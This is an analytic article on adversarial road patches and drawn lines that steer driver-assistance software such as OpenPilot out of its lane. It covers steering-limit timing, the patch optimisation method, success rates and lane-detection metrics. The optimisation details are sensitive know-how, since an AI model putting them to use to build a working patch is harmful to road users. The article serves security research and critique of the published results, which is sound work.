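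The remaining proposals leave lane detection unchanged but have the steering also take account of oncoming traffic, radar, lidar or GPS. Jing and colleagues tested none of their defences, but their crossroads run supports this last group. A less sensitive detector might have missed the stickers, but it would not have helped once the car was on the wrong side of the road, following the real centre line.

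## How does a road patch steer a car that corrects its course in every frame?

Jing and colleagues scored each marking on a single camera image. This isn't enough to design a patch that pushes a car out of a clearly marked lane, because one misread frame barely moves the car. Sato and colleagues calculated that a car travelling at 45 mph, with steering limited to 1.25° per frame, shifts by at most 0.3 mm in one frame.

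Even that figure is too high. By a rough calculation with a typical steering ratio, the car moves sideways 0.27 mm if the steering wheel is already at the full 1.25° when the frame begins, and only 0.09 mm if it turns there gradually. When a correct frame follows, the controller turns the wheel back. The car then points about 0.03° away from its old heading and would drift roughly a centimetre per second if the next few frames didn't correct this too.

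Sato and colleagues treat the steering limit as the basic obstacle for an attacker. They took its value from Tinkla, a hobby project for Teslas, although the simulated car in most of their tests is a Toyota RAV4. Tesla's own software seems to have a similar limit, since Tessie's *APP_w041_autopilotRateSaturated*, a third-party page about Tesla alerts, describes a warning that appears when Autopilot commands the steering wheel to turn faster than the car allows.

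Sato and colleagues designed the dirty road patch to steer a car even though it corrects its course in every frame. They described it briefly in March 2020, reported further tests in February 2021 and presented the full method at USENIX Security in August 2021. They say that by 7 July 2021 they had informed 13 companies that develop lane centering, and that ten had replied and begun to investigate.

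### Twenty frames in a row

Steering errors build up over consecutive misread frames, and Sato and colleagues calculate the resulting movement with the kinematic bicycle model. It replaces the two front wheels with one and the two rear wheels with one, and assumes that each wheel rolls exactly where it points. If the car travels at speed v, has a distance L between its axles and holds its front wheel at an angle δ, its heading ψ and sideways position y change at the rates

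dψ/dt = (v/L) · tan δ

dy/dt = v · sin ψ

For small angles, tan δ is almost equal to δ and sin ψ to ψ. If the front wheels start straight and turn at a constant rate r, then δ = rt after a time t. Adding up the changes gives ψ = vrt²/(2L) and

y = v²rt³/(6L).

The following numbers are a rough calculation and do not appear in the researchers' papers. The car travels at 20 m/s, about 45 mph, and its steering wheel turns at its limit of 25° per second. The distance between the axles is 2.66 m, from Kelley Blue Book's *2017 Toyota RAV4 Specs, Features & Options*, since the researchers simulated that model. I assume the front wheels turn 1° for every 15° the steering wheel turns, so r is 1.67°, or 0.029 radians, per second. The formula then becomes y = 0.73t³, with y in metres and t in seconds.

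| Time | Misread frames | Steering wheel | Change of heading | Sideways movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 1 | 1.25° | 0.02° | 0.09 mm |
| 0.25 s | 5 | 6.25° | 0.4° | 1.1 cm |
| 0.50 s | 10 | 12.5° | 1.6° | 9 cm |
| 0.75 s | 15 | 18.75° | 3.5° | 31 cm |
| 1.00 s | 20 | 25° | 6.3° | 73 cm |

The car drifts 0.735 m sideways in about 1.0 second, which is enough to begin leaving a 3.6 m lane. More than half of that movement happens in the last quarter of the second.

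This calculation assumes that the car keeps a constant speed, the steering responds without delay, and the controller commands the maximum rate the whole time. It also uses a fixed limit of 25° per second, whereas in production cars the limit often applies to steering torque and depends on speed. Finally, it leaves out tyre slip. By the end of the second, the car's sideways acceleration would be about 4.4 m/s², nearly half the acceleration due to gravity. Real tyres slip noticeably under such a load, so the car would turn less than the formula predicts.

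The time depends only on the cube root of these quantities. A steering ratio of 13 gives 0.96 seconds and a ratio of 18 gives 1.07 seconds. If slip reduced the turning by a third, the time would rise to about 1.15 seconds.

The early results fit the same pattern. In their preliminary paper, Sato and colleagues report how long the car took to reach a lateral deviation of 0.745 m, the sideways distance between its paths with and without the patch. It took 1.3 seconds at 72 km/h, 1.0 at 105 km/h and 0.9 at 126 km/h. The formula gives 1.0, 0.8 and 0.7 seconds, so the reported times are about 30% longer. The difference could be explained by a steering wheel turning at slightly under half its maximum rate on average, or by a delay of 0.2 to 0.3 seconds before the turn begins. However, the match is little evidence about real cars, because the researchers also used the bicycle model.

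*Deployability Improvement, Stealthiness User Study, and Safety Impact Assessment on Real Vehicle* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2021) likewise reports that the effect starts about one second before the car leaves its lane.

The present limit in Comma.ai's *Safety* allows a car to move one metre in 0.9 seconds, slightly faster than the 1.1 seconds given by the formula, so the turn in the example is within OpenPilot's stated limits.

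### The correction that the patch has to outweigh

The car's normal feedback works against the attack from the moment the car begins to turn. After 0.75 seconds in the example, the car is 31 cm left of its old path and points 3.5° to the left. On a straight road, a correct detector would now place the middle of the lane 1.5 m to the right of the car's heading at 20 m ahead, up from 0.6 m at half a second.

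The controller would respond to that by steering firmly back to the right. To keep the car turning left, the patch must cause an error large enough to cancel the real offset and also bend the path to the left. The error must therefore grow from frame to frame, even as the camera's view of the patch changes because the car is approaching it and swinging to one side.

Designing the patch is a circular problem because the car's path depends on the patch, the camera's views depend on the path, and whether the patch works depends on those views. Optimising the patch for frames from an ordinary drive uses the wrong views, because the car in those frames stayed in the middle of its lane.

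Expectation over Transformation (EoT) is a common way to prepare an adversarial pattern for changing views. It shifts and rotates the pattern at random during design and looks for a version that works well on average. For comparison, Sato and colleagues built an EoT attack that had the same objective as their own method but used only one camera frame. With the longest patches, the EoT attack succeeded in half of the scenarios, while their own method succeeded in all.

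The researchers attribute the advantage to simulating the car's movement, but their comparison does not quite isolate that effect. The EoT version used one frame in which the whole patch was visible, usually one of the first four, so it left out the later frames, in which the car has reached the patch and the camera captures only part of it. Using all the recorded frames while leaving the car in its original position would have separated the benefit of more frames from the benefit of simulated steering, but they report no such test. The geometry above still gives a strong reason to expect that the steering matters, since the real lane has moved a long way across the image by the end of the manoeuvre.

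### Redrawing the road from where the car would be

Adversarial patterns typically take thousands of rounds of optimisation, so testing each new patch with a real car is impractical. A driving simulator could replace the car, but the attacker would first need a detailed three-dimensional copy of the road, and starting the simulator each time would slow the search. The researchers' method needs only one recorded drive along the road without a patch. It edits the recorded frames to show what the camera would have seen from a different position. They compare this to Google Street View, which produces views in every direction from a limited number of photographs.

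The program first converts a frame into a bird's-eye view. A metre of road then covers the same number of pixels everywhere, instead of fewer in the distance than near the car, so the program can put the patch in the same place on the road in every frame. It then shifts and rotates the whole picture to match the position and heading of the simulated car. Finally, it converts the picture back to the camera's perspective, crops it to the area that the network uses and passes it to the lane-centering software.

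The software runs as it would in a car and returns a steering angle. The bicycle model uses this angle to move the simulated car forward by one frame. The program then shifts and rotates the next frame according to the difference between the car's new position and its position in the original recording. The two positions are the same in the first frame and separate from then on if the patch works.

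The converted pictures have gaps, because a camera moved a metre to the right would capture things the original camera never recorded. The researchers show an example with a shift of 1 m and a rotation of 10°, in which the edges of the picture are missing or distorted but the cropped area is complete. A car that has moved 0.73 m and turned by about 6°, as in the worked example, is within that range. The method is probably less reliable once the car is well into the next lane.

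It also treats the road as flat. Paint and stains lie on the surface and convert accurately, but anything that stands up from the road, such as another vehicle, comes out stretched. The researchers avoided much of this problem by choosing sections of road where the vehicle ahead was at least several seconds away.

### Why the researchers optimised the lane and not the steering

The loop lets the program test a patch, but the program also needs a way to improve it. A white-box attack does this by using the gradient of a number it tries to raise or lower. The obvious choice is the steering angle, which earlier attacks had used against networks that output it directly.

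OpenPilot uses model predictive control to search possible steering plans for the steering angle, and the researchers found that this kind of step generally gives no usable gradient with respect to the camera image. They could calculate which way changing a pixel would move a detected lane line, but not which way it would turn the steering wheel.

They therefore chose a substitute that comes just before lateral control, the path that the controller tries to follow. If the path bends to the left, the controller steers left. They call the substitute the lane-bending objective. For an attack to the left, the program looks for the patch that gives the largest value of

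Σ_t Σ_d ρ_t′(d) − λ‖Ω_t‖.

Here ρ_t(d) is the sideways position of the desired path at a distance d ahead of the car in frame t, and ρ_t′(d) is the slope of the path there. The program adds up the slopes over all points and frames. Ω_t is the part of the camera image that contains the patch, and ‖Ω_t‖ measures how strongly the pattern stands out there. λ sets how much weight the program gives to keeping the patch inconspicuous. For an attack to the right instead of the left, the program looks for slopes in the opposite direction.

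(The papers print the second term with a plus sign and reverse the sign of the whole expression to change direction. Taken literally, that would reward a conspicuous patch in one of the two directions, so the researchers' program presumably treats the penalty separately.)

A straight lane has a slope of zero everywhere, so it adds nothing to the sum. The false bend from the first section, y = 0.001x², has slopes of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08 at distances of 10, 20, 30 and 40 m, for a sum of 0.20. If the bend were twice as sharp, the sum would be 0.40. A patch that bends the path in only one frame adds little, since the sum includes all the other frames too.

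OpenPilot keeps a memory of earlier frames, so a change to the patch can raise the slope in a later frame even if it has little effect in the frame where it first appears. The gradient of the sum also includes this later effect.

The slope of the path gives the direction in which the car should point, while the wheel angle depends on how quickly that direction changes. The preliminary paper therefore slightly overstates the link when it calls the path's derivatives essentially the wheel angles that the car needs. On the bend above, the slope keeps rising, but a car with 2.66 m between its axles needs a constant front-wheel angle of 0.3°, or about 4.6° at the steering wheel. The difference matters little in practice, because a path that begins straight ahead of the car must curve to reach a steep slope, so a search for steep slopes also finds paths that require steering.

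Besides the substitute, the loop runs the real steering calculation in every frame, and the program stops only when the simulated car has moved far enough sideways. The simulated drive would therefore reveal a patch that bent the detected path without turning the car. The score that Jing and colleagues used for their stickers included no such check.

### Getting a gradient through the curve fitting

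The network outputs points along each lane line, but the objective needs a smooth curve with a slope. A ready-made curve-fitting routine returns only the curve, not how it would change if a point moved. The researchers needed both, so they wrote the fitting step as an explicit formula.

Least squares chooses the curve with the smallest total squared distance from the points. For a polynomial, the solution is

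ξ = (VᵀV)⁻¹VᵀP.

P is the list of sideways positions that the network gives for a line, and ξ is the list of coefficients of the fitted curve. V is a table with one row for each distance d, containing 1, d, d² and d³ for a cubic curve. Since the points always lie at the same distances, V and the expression in front of P never change. Each coefficient is therefore a weighted sum of the positions in P, with weights that the program can calculate in advance.

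If a program fits a straight line to three points at distances of 1, 2 and 3 m, the line's slope is half the difference between the sideways positions of the third and first points. Moving the third point 10 cm to the left therefore always tilts the line by 5 cm per metre, wherever the other two points are. The formula for a cubic curve has more terms but works the same way.

The program fits the left and right lines separately and averages their coefficients to get the path. It can then trace a pixel's effect through the network to the points, then to the coefficients, and then to the slope.

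The plain average is another simplification, because OpenPilot also blends in the network's own predicted path and weights everything by confidence. A change that looks useful by the gradient may therefore have less effect in the real software. The simulated drive includes the full blend, so this error can waste search rounds but should not make a useless patch look successful.

### Combining many views into one patch

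Each frame produces its own gradient, and the gradients do not line up because the same stain on the patch might cover two pixels in one frame and two hundred in another, at a different place in the image. The program converts the gradients to the bird's-eye view, where each point on the patch has a fixed position, and averages them there.

It gives more weight to frames in which the patch covers more pixels. Without this weighting, the early frames would dominate because they show the whole patch, though it is small and far away. But the table above shows that most of the sideways movement comes late, after the car has approached and turned.

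The researchers converted the gradients approximately, by treating them like pictures and projecting them onto the road. An exact calculation would need the derivative of the image-conversion code. They argue that the approximation works because the scale changes little between consecutive frames. The finished patches support this to some extent, since badly wrong gradients would not have produced patches that steer the simulated car.

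Adam, a standard optimisation algorithm that uses earlier gradients to adjust the size of each step, then changes the patch slightly. The new patch sends the simulated car along a somewhat different path, so the program must redraw all the frames before the next step. Sato and colleagues' slides describe this as updating the patch and the car's trajectory in turn. The program treats the views as fixed within each round, so if a change to the patch would move the car and alter later views, the program doesn't account for that until the next round.

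The program also adds small random errors to the simulated car's sideways position and heading, and blurs both the patch and the gradients. Patterns that work only from one exact position or in perfectly sharp pictures do badly under these conditions, so the search moves away from them.

### Limits on the pattern

A program free to choose any colours could paint the patch bright red or draw a new lane across it. Sato and colleagues restrict it to patterns that could pass for dirt on a repaired road. The patch starts as a uniform asphalt colour, and four rules apply to the changes:

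- **Colour:** The pattern contains only shades of grey. The program may brighten a pixel but not darken it or change its hue, because dust and stains on asphalt mostly look pale.
- **Brightness:** Every pixel must stay darker than the paint of the real lane lines. The penalty in the objective also favours small changes below this ceiling.
- **Area:** Only a set share of the pixels may change, 50% in the main tests. The others keep the asphalt colour.
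- **Lane lines:** If the patch covers a real line, the program redraws the line exactly as it was.

The preliminary version simply kept the patch between the lane lines. The later patches were wider than a lane, so the researchers had to redraw the lines. They note that the attack would be easier if they didn't have to preserve the lane lines, but they did so partly because a patch that removed them would look less like legitimate roadwork.

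As intended, raising the penalty weight λ reduced the average pixel change, from 7.1% of the full brightness range at λ = 0.0001 to 3.3% at 0.001 and 1.8% at 0.01. The researchers used 0.001 in most of their later tests. The largest change stayed at about 20% in all three cases. Some pixels probably reached the brightness ceiling every time, while the penalty mainly reduced the changes in the rest of the pattern.

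Unlike the markings in a fake-lane attack, the pattern between the real lines need not resemble a line at all.

### Errors in the simulated car

The patch is designed only for the views that the bicycle model predicts, so a real car that moves differently will view the pattern from positions outside those predictions. The bicycle model is attractive because it takes less computing than models that include the tyres. Kong, Pfeiffer and colleagues, in *Kinematic and Dynamic Vehicle Models for Autonomous Driving Control Design*, compared a bicycle model and a more detailed model with experimental data. Sato and colleagues cite this work for an average error of about 8 cm when the model updates ten times a second, and scale it down to 0.8 cm for OpenPilot's hundred updates a second.

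They then tested finished patches with random errors in the car's position at every update. The patches still worked in 97.5% of scenarios with errors of up to 1.2 cm, and in 95% with errors of up to 9.6 cm.

The test with small errors is more convincing, because large errors may have helped push some cars far enough for the attack to count as successful. Random errors of up to 9.6 cm, a hundred times a second, would typically add up to about half a metre in 0.8 seconds if the steering did not correct them. The researchers counted an attack on a local road as successful at a deviation of only 0.285 m. Help from the errors would also explain why the average time to success was shorter with large errors than with none.

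Random errors also disrupt the attack less than tyre slip would. They push the car left in one update and right in the next, so they partly cancel. Slip makes the car turn less than the model predicts in every frame of a hard turn, so the lag accumulates. The camera would then reach each part of the patch closer to the middle of the lane than planned. The patches were fairly tolerant of different starting positions within the lane, which suggests that a moderate lag would not stop them, but the researchers did not test this by adding random errors.

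## Where must a marking lie, and how large must it be?

Sato and colleagues tested the dirty road patch on recordings from comma2k19, a dataset with more than 33 hours of driving between San Jose and San Francisco. People drove a 2017 Toyota RAV4 while OpenPilot's dashcam device filmed the road. The researchers searched the recordings by hand for moments with no vehicle close ahead and chose 40 ten-second clips, half from highways and half from local roads. For each clip, they designed one patch to push the car left and another to push it right, which made 80 scenarios.

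They then replayed each clip with the patch drawn into the images, using the simulated car from the previous section and OpenPilot 0.7.0's lane detection. No patch was placed on a real road in these tests.

### When the car counts as out of its lane

A car in the middle of its lane has the same gap on both sides,

(L − C)/2,

where L is the width of the lane and C the width of the car. Sato and colleagues used standard US lane widths, 3.6 m for highways and 2.7 m for local roads. Their results imply a car width of 2.13 m, which includes the mirrors:

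Highway: (3.6 − 2.13)/2 = 0.735 m

Local road: (2.7 − 2.13)/2 = 0.285 m

At these distances, a mirror reaches the lane line while the tyres are still inside it. An attack succeeded if the car moved sideways from its original path by at least the threshold within 2.5 seconds, which the researchers took as a driver's average reaction time. The threshold matches the distance to the lane line only if the car would have driven down the middle of the lane without the patch.

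The local threshold is low, at 0.285 m, because 2.7 m is narrow for a lane. In a 3 m lane, the car would have to move 0.435 m, about 50% farther. The extra distance adds little time because the car's sideways speed keeps increasing. At 45 mph, the formula from the previous section gives 0.73 seconds for 0.285 m and 0.84 seconds for 0.435 m.

### Nearly every search found a working patch

The researchers ran all 80 scenarios at three levels of visibility, which they set with the penalty weight λ.

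| Visibility of the pattern | λ | Success rate | Mean time to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.01 | 97.5% (78 of 80) | 0.903 s |
| Middle | 0.001 | 100% | 0.887 s |
| Highest | 0.0001 | 100% | 0.886 s |

The mean times combine both road types and leave out the two failures. A more visible pattern hardly made the attack faster, probably because the steering limit leaves little time to save. If the steering wheel turned at its limit from the start, a car would reach the local threshold in 0.73 seconds at 45 mph and the highway threshold in 0.78 seconds at 65 mph.

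The success rates measure how reliably the method finds a patch for a known stretch of road. The researchers designed each patch for one clip and tested it on the same clip, with the same model of the car's movement. The search also ran until the simulated car had moved far enough, so the procedure itself partly produces the high success rate. A patch on a real road would face conditions that the search did not include. The clips came from one car model on one route, and the researchers picked them for light traffic.

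### Why short patches fail more often

The patches in these tests were 5.4 m wide and 24 to 36 m long. They extend past the lane line on each side by 0.9 m in a 3.6 m highway lane and by 1.35 m in a 2.7 m local lane.

Sato and colleagues then varied the length and compared the patch with two simpler attacks. One was the single-frame version of Expectation over Transformation (EoT), described in the previous section. The other was a solid white line, 10 cm wide, drawn straight across the same area of road.

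| Length of the area | Dirty road patch | Single-frame EoT | Drawn white line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66.25% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 18 m | 82.5% | 8.75% | 13.75% |
| 24 m | 90.75% | 21.25% | 31.25% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% | 53.75% |

(The 90.75% is probably a misprint. With 80 scenarios, 72 successes would be 90% and 73 would be 91.25%.)

All three attacks worked better with longer markings. A rough calculation shows why the optimised patch needs to be long. The patch begins 7 m ahead of the car, so a car at 65 mph passes the far end of a 12 m patch after 19 m, or 0.65 seconds. Even with the steering turning at its limit, the car would need 0.78 seconds to reach the highway threshold. It may still cross the line because it is already pointing to one side when the patch ends, but the software can then detect the real lane again and steer back. A 36 m patch gives the attack about 1.5 seconds. Both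 times are somewhat shorter in practice because the camera can't see the road directly in front of the bumper.

At 45 mph the same 12 m patch lasts 0.94 seconds, longer than the 0.73 seconds needed for the local threshold. Short patches should therefore have failed mostly on highways. The published rates combine the two road types, so they don't show whether this happened.

### False lines next to real ones

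The drawn lines are relevant to whether a false line can override real paint, a question that Tencent Keen Security Lab and Jing and colleagues left open.

On OpenPilot 0.7.0, a 12 m false line moved the car far enough in only 2 of 80 scenarios, even though the researchers kept the most successful of more than 700 candidates for each scenario. To generate the candidates, they marked points every 20 cm along the near and far edges of the area and connected each near point with each far point. All the lines were the same white as the real paint. Sato and colleagues put the length of the Tencent stickers at under 5 m, shorter than anything they tested themselves.

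The likely reason is that, where both lane lines are already on the road, a false line has to replace one of them in the network's output despite strong evidence for the real line and information carried over from earlier frames. A gap in the markings removes most of this conflicting evidence, so a few marks may be enough. The dirty road patch avoids the problem because it bends the detected lines instead of adding a new one.

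This explanation fits the results, but none of these studies tested the same marking with and without real lines. The tests without lines used a Tesla and those with lines used OpenPilot, so some of the difference could come from the software.

A long false line can also misdirect a car where real lane lines exist. A single 36 m line steered the car past the threshold in 43 of 80 scenarios. Sato and colleagues conclude that line-style markings, "especially" short ones, can barely affect a production system where lane lines exist, but their table supports this only for short markings.

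They also go too far in describing the drawn line as an upper bound for this style of attack, because they tested only one straight line at a time, and a pair of lines could imitate both edges of a lane. In OpenPilot simulations reported in *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack*, pairs of narrow bright stripes inside a shadow caused violations in up to 100% of runs in two of three scenarios. The shadow may have helped by making real markings harder to detect, so this is not a clean comparison either, but the result still makes it hard to treat 2.5% as an upper bound for line-shaped marks.

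Sato and colleagues say on their project page that an attacker would not simply draw a line because drawn lines have lower success rates and because drivers could easily foresee the effect and take over at once. The second reason is plausible for a solid white line running diagonally across a lane, but they did not test it. Their survey showed drivers patches, with and without the pattern, but no drawn lines.

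### Cars that start off-centre

A real driver or an earlier correction may leave the car to one side of its lane when it reaches the patch. The researchers had designed the patches in the main test for a car in the middle of the lane, so they tested the same patches again from 27 starting positions. The car started at nine positions across the lane, from almost touching the left line to almost touching the right, at each of three distances from the patch. The researchers also added small random errors to the car's movement.

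The patches succeeded in 98% to 100% of scenarios when the car started in the middle of the lane. The rate fell steadily as the starting position moved toward the sides, to 93% or 94% at the far left and 88% or 89% at the far right. Starting up to a metre closer to the patch made almost no difference, which makes sense because the car covers about a metre between frames.

These rates are harder to interpret than those for a centred car. If the researchers compared each shifted car with its own path without the patch, a car that started beside the right-hand line could deviate 0.735 m to the left and still be inside its lane. Some of the successes would then be large swerves rather than lane departures. A car that deviated 0.735 m toward the nearer line would end up well past it.

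The design assumes that the car drives at the speed limit. The random errors in these tests shift the car slightly forward or back at each step but don't make it consistently faster or slower, so they don't test the patch at other speeds. A car at a different speed follows a different curve over the same patch, and its camera captures more or fewer frames as it crosses.

### Three versions of OpenPilot

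The patch depends on a particular neural network, so Sato and colleagues repeated the test on two older versions of OpenPilot whose networks differ from the one in 0.7.0. Version 0.5.9 has a much smaller network, with 1.6 million parameters in 49 layers, and carries information from frame to frame in a simpler way. Version 0.6.6 has the largest network of the three, with 4.2 million parameters in 124 layers.

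With new patches designed for each version, the attack succeeded in 100% of scenarios on 0.5.9, after 0.919 seconds on average, and in 90% on 0.6.6, after 0.940 seconds. The 2019 release, 0.7.0, was therefore easier to attack than 0.6.6, which came before it and has a larger network. The researchers suspect that 0.6.6 was harder to attack because it uses batch normalisation, a step that rescales the values passing between layers. Of the two larger networks, only the one in 0.6.6 has this step. The researchers also note that other research has found that batch normalisation makes networks easier to fool. Comparing two networks that also differ in size can't show which effect it has.

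A better test of an attacker's chances used patches designed for one version on the other two. These patches succeeded 63% of the time on average. That is high for an attack on a network it was not designed for, and the researchers compare it to the best rates for small image-recognition networks. It also means that an update to the car's software would have stopped more than a third of the attacks, even without being intended as a defense. The average covers six pairings, and without separate figures, readers can't tell whether the rates were all near 63% or varied widely.

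All three networks come from the same company, which may have trained them on similar recordings, so transfer between them is weak evidence that the attack would work on a Tesla or a General Motors car. The 2021 paper calls it unclear whether other popular systems are vulnerable. The project page answers "No" to the question of whether the attack is specific to OpenPilot, on the grounds that other systems probably also use neural networks, which are generally vulnerable to adversarial attacks. That is a reason to test other systems, but it doesn't show that this patch, or one like it, would steer them.

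Sato and colleagues also expect the method to work in a black-box setting, either by estimating the gradient from many trials or by transferring a patch from a known model. Their only relevant result is the 63%, which involves models from one family.

### A tennis court on the road

A patch 5.4 m wide and 36 m long covers 194 m², about as much as a singles tennis court. The strip that Jing and colleagues stuck on the ground, 1 cm wide and 1.5 m long, covers 0.015 m². Any judgement of how serious the two attacks are has to start from this difference in area, a factor of about 13,000. A few stickers leave a small mark, but laying the large patch on a road in use would be a considerable piece of construction, and the patch would suit only the stretch of road in the original recording.

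In *WIP*, a short workshop paper, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2021) concede that the attack had "major limitations on deployability", so they use only part of the area. The program divides the full patch into 15 rectangles of 1.8 by 7.2 m, keeps the ones where the pattern differs most from plain asphalt and leaves the road bare elsewhere. It chooses them during the search, so it can adapt the remaining pieces to the gaps.

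| Pieces | Total area | Success rate | Mean time to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (full patch) | 194 m² | 100% | 0.89 s |
| 12 | 156 m² | 98.8% | 0.94 s |
| 8 | 104 m² | 93.8% | 1.28 s |
| 6 | 78 m² | 76.3% | 1.63 s |

Eight pieces succeeded in 93.8% of scenarios, compared with 82.5% for an unbroken patch 18 m long, though they cover only slightly more road than the patch's 97 m². This fits the timing calculation above, since pieces spread over a longer stretch can influence more frames. But the gaps slow the attack. With six pieces, the car took nearly twice as long to reach the threshold as with the full patch, which gives a driver longer to notice that something is wrong.

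The researchers estimate that dividing the patch into eight pieces would roughly halve the effort of laying it. Each piece would still cover 13 m², about the floor area of a small bedroom. The researchers placed all the pieces perfectly in the edited pictures used for testing, and they report no test with pieces slightly out of line. They also warn that separate pieces might attract more attention than one patch. Their survey of drivers used only the single patch, so its results don't carry over to the eight-piece version, which is supposed to be the practical one.

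Dirt could also be a problem for an object this large on a busy road. Sato and colleagues expect the patch to tolerate some leaves or stains, though they have not tested this, and to fail if most of its surface is covered.

*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* rates the dirty road patch as stealthy but impractical, because it has to be long and tailored to each vehicle. The paper promotes a rival attack, which it rates as practical, and it also rates the stickers of Jing and colleagues as impractical because they require access to the inside of a Tesla's computer. Its objection to the patch's size is still sound, and making the patch in eight pieces only partly solves the problem. The objection about tailoring is less clear-cut. The patch does depend on the car's dimensions and steering, but it tolerated random errors in the car's movement well, and the transfer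 tests suggest that the software version matters too.

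## Does a fooled lane detector always mean a car that leaves its lane?

A lane detector can misplace both lines while the car stays in the middle of its lane, and errors that hardly lower the detector's benchmark score can send the car over the line. This matters because most research on lane detection doesn't involve steering a real or simulated car. Researchers compare the detected lines with lines that people have marked in the images, and some judge attacks the same way.

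### Accuracy and F1

The best-known benchmark comes from TuSimple, a self-driving truck company that held a lane detection competition in 2017. The dataset has 6,408 annotated images of 1280 by 720 pixels (TuSimple, 2024).

The benchmark compares detected and real lines at regularly spaced rows of the image. A detected point counts as correct if it lies within 20 pixels of the real line in that row, and accuracy is the share of correct points. A line with 36 correct points out of 40 has an accuracy of 90%.

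The F1 score counts whole lines. A detected line is correct if its accuracy reaches 85%. Precision is the share of detected lines that are correct, recall is the share of real lines that the detector found, and

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

If a detector finds both lines of a lane but also reports a third that doesn't exist, precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. If it reports only the two real lines, with accuracies of 100% and 84%, the second counts as a complete miss. F1 is then 0.5, although the average accuracy is 92%.

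In *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, Sato and Chen (2022) object that nobody has justified the limits of 20 pixels and 85%. They also point out that the benchmark treats all lines equally. Missing the left line of the car's own lane lowers the score as much as missing the far line of the next lane, but only the first mistake is likely to change the car's path.

### Equal scores, different steering

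This example uses the invented camera from the section on fainter markings, which has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and is mounted 1.4 m above the road. The benchmark checks 40 rows, ten pixels apart, beginning just below the horizon. The lowest row shows the road 3.5 m ahead, and the top three show it at 47, 70 and 140 m. Twenty pixels correspond to 10 cm at a distance of 5 m and to 1.4 m at 70 m, so the test is strict near the car and lenient far away.

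The car drives at 45 mph in the middle of a straight 3.6 m lane, and the detector makes the same error on both lines in every frame.

| Error | Accuracy | F1 | Effect on the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three farthest points are wrong | 92.5% | 1 | Very little |
| The lines bend gently to the left from the car onward | 92.5% | 1 | Reaches the lane line after 1.9 seconds |
| Each line is 0.3 m too far out | 22.5% | 0 | None |

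In the first case, the nearest wrong point is always more than two seconds ahead. The controller steers mainly by the closer part of the path, so the car barely moves sideways, as long as the curve fitting doesn't spread the error to nearer points.

In the second case, the false bend follows y = 0.0005x², half as sharp as the one in the first section. The error is 10 pixels at 20 m and reaches 20 pixels only at 40 m, so again only the top three points fail. But the bend starts at the car, and the car follows it, moving 0.735 m sideways after 38 m. If the annotators had marked the road only up to 40 m, this detector would have scored 100%.

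The third detector fails at every row closer than 15 m, but its two errors cancel when the software averages the lines, so the midline is exactly right.

### Four types of detector under attack

A year before their paper on metrics, the same two researchers compared four types of lane detector in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*. They chose one published network of each type, all trained on TuSimple images.

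SCNN uses segmentation, estimating whether each pixel belongs to a lane line, and a later step joins the pixels into curves. Tesla's lane detection in the Tencent tests worked in a similar way. UltraFast uses row-wise classification, picking the place in each image row where a line is most likely to cross. PolyLaneNet outputs the coefficients of a curve directly. This takes little computing, but the network tends to produce straight lines because most of the lines it was trained on were straight. LaneATT starts with a fixed set of straight lines, called anchors, and estimates how likely each one is to match a real lane line and how far it has to shift sideways at each row.

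The researchers attacked all four with a white-box dirty road patch, a black-box version of the patch and a drawn line. For the black-box patch, they estimated the gradient from repeated trials. For the drawn line, a search program chose the two end points and the width. Each attack was designed to shift the average position of the detected lines, weighted by the network's confidence in them, to one side.

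The researchers first measured each detector's accuracy and F1 score in 60 attack scenarios on TuSimple images. They then connected each detector to OpenPilot's lateral control and simulated 40 scenarios on highway recordings from comma2k19. A simulated attack counted as successful if it moved the car at least 0.735 m in the intended direction within 2.5 seconds.

| Detector | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, white-box patch | Accuracy, drawn line | Attack success, white-box patch | Attack success, drawn line |
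|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 94% | 51% | 78% | 78% | 90% |
| SCNN | 89% | 58% | 72% | 78% | 58% |
| UltraFast | 87% | 36% | 58% | 75% | 83% |
| PolyLaneNet | 72% | 53% | 68% | 48% | 30% |

The mismatch between detection accuracy and steering is clearest in LaneATT, which kept the highest accuracy against drawn lines even though those lines steered its car off course more often than any other detector's. PolyLaneNet had the lowest accuracy without an attack, but its car was the hardest to misdirect.

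The paper overstates the difference between the two evaluations when it calls their results "completely opposite". UltraFast did badly on both measures when the attacker drew a line. With the white-box patch, the success rates of LaneATT, SCNN and UltraFast differ by one scenario out of 40.

The two evaluations also used different recordings. TuSimple's images are brighter and have more contrast, and the researchers suspect that LaneATT was fitted too closely to them. Even without an attack, the simulated car strayed more than 0.735 m from the human driver's path in 5% of cases with PolyLaneNet and 20% to 30% with the others. The researchers blame the simplified car model and unsteady human driving. But both were the same for all four detectors, so they can't explain why the car strayed six times as often with SCNN as with PolyLaneNet.

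PolyLaneNet's result is probably due partly to its bias toward straight lines, which suits highways. It was also less robust than it appears in the table. Lines designed for LaneATT pushed the car using PolyLaneNet out of its lane, to one side or the other, in 90% of scenarios, compared with only 48% for lines designed for PolyLaneNet. The search had therefore failed to find the lines that worked best against PolyLaneNet.

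The black-box patch succeeded in only 25% to 53% of scenarios, and a drawn line succeeded more often against every detector. Sato and colleagues had expected their patch to work without knowledge of the network's internals, but these results only weakly support that. The researchers suspect that the restrictions on the pattern make it too hard to optimise by trial and error.

### Scoring the car's path instead

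In 2022, Sato and Chen proposed two measures based on where the car goes. The first, end-to-end lateral deviation (E2E-LD), is the car's greatest distance from the middle of the lane during a closed-loop drive:

E2E-LD = max |L_t − C_t|, for all frames t up to T_E.

L_t is the car's sideways position in frame t, and C_t is the position of the lane centre in that frame. T_E is 20 frames, or one second. The dirty-road-patch tests compared the car's position with its path without the patch. E2E-LD uses the lane centre as its reference instead, so it is rarely zero even in normal driving.

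Simulating a whole drive is too slow to repeat throughout the training of a network. The second measure, per-frame simulated lateral deviation (PSLD), therefore needs the detector for only one frame. The simulated car steers by the detected lines in that frame and by the true lane centre afterwards:

PSLD = (1/T_p) · max |L̃_t − C_t|, for frames t from 1 to T_p.

L̃_t is the sideways position of this partly corrected car. If one misread frame makes the car stray by up to 5 mm over the next ten frames, PSLD is 0.5 mm.

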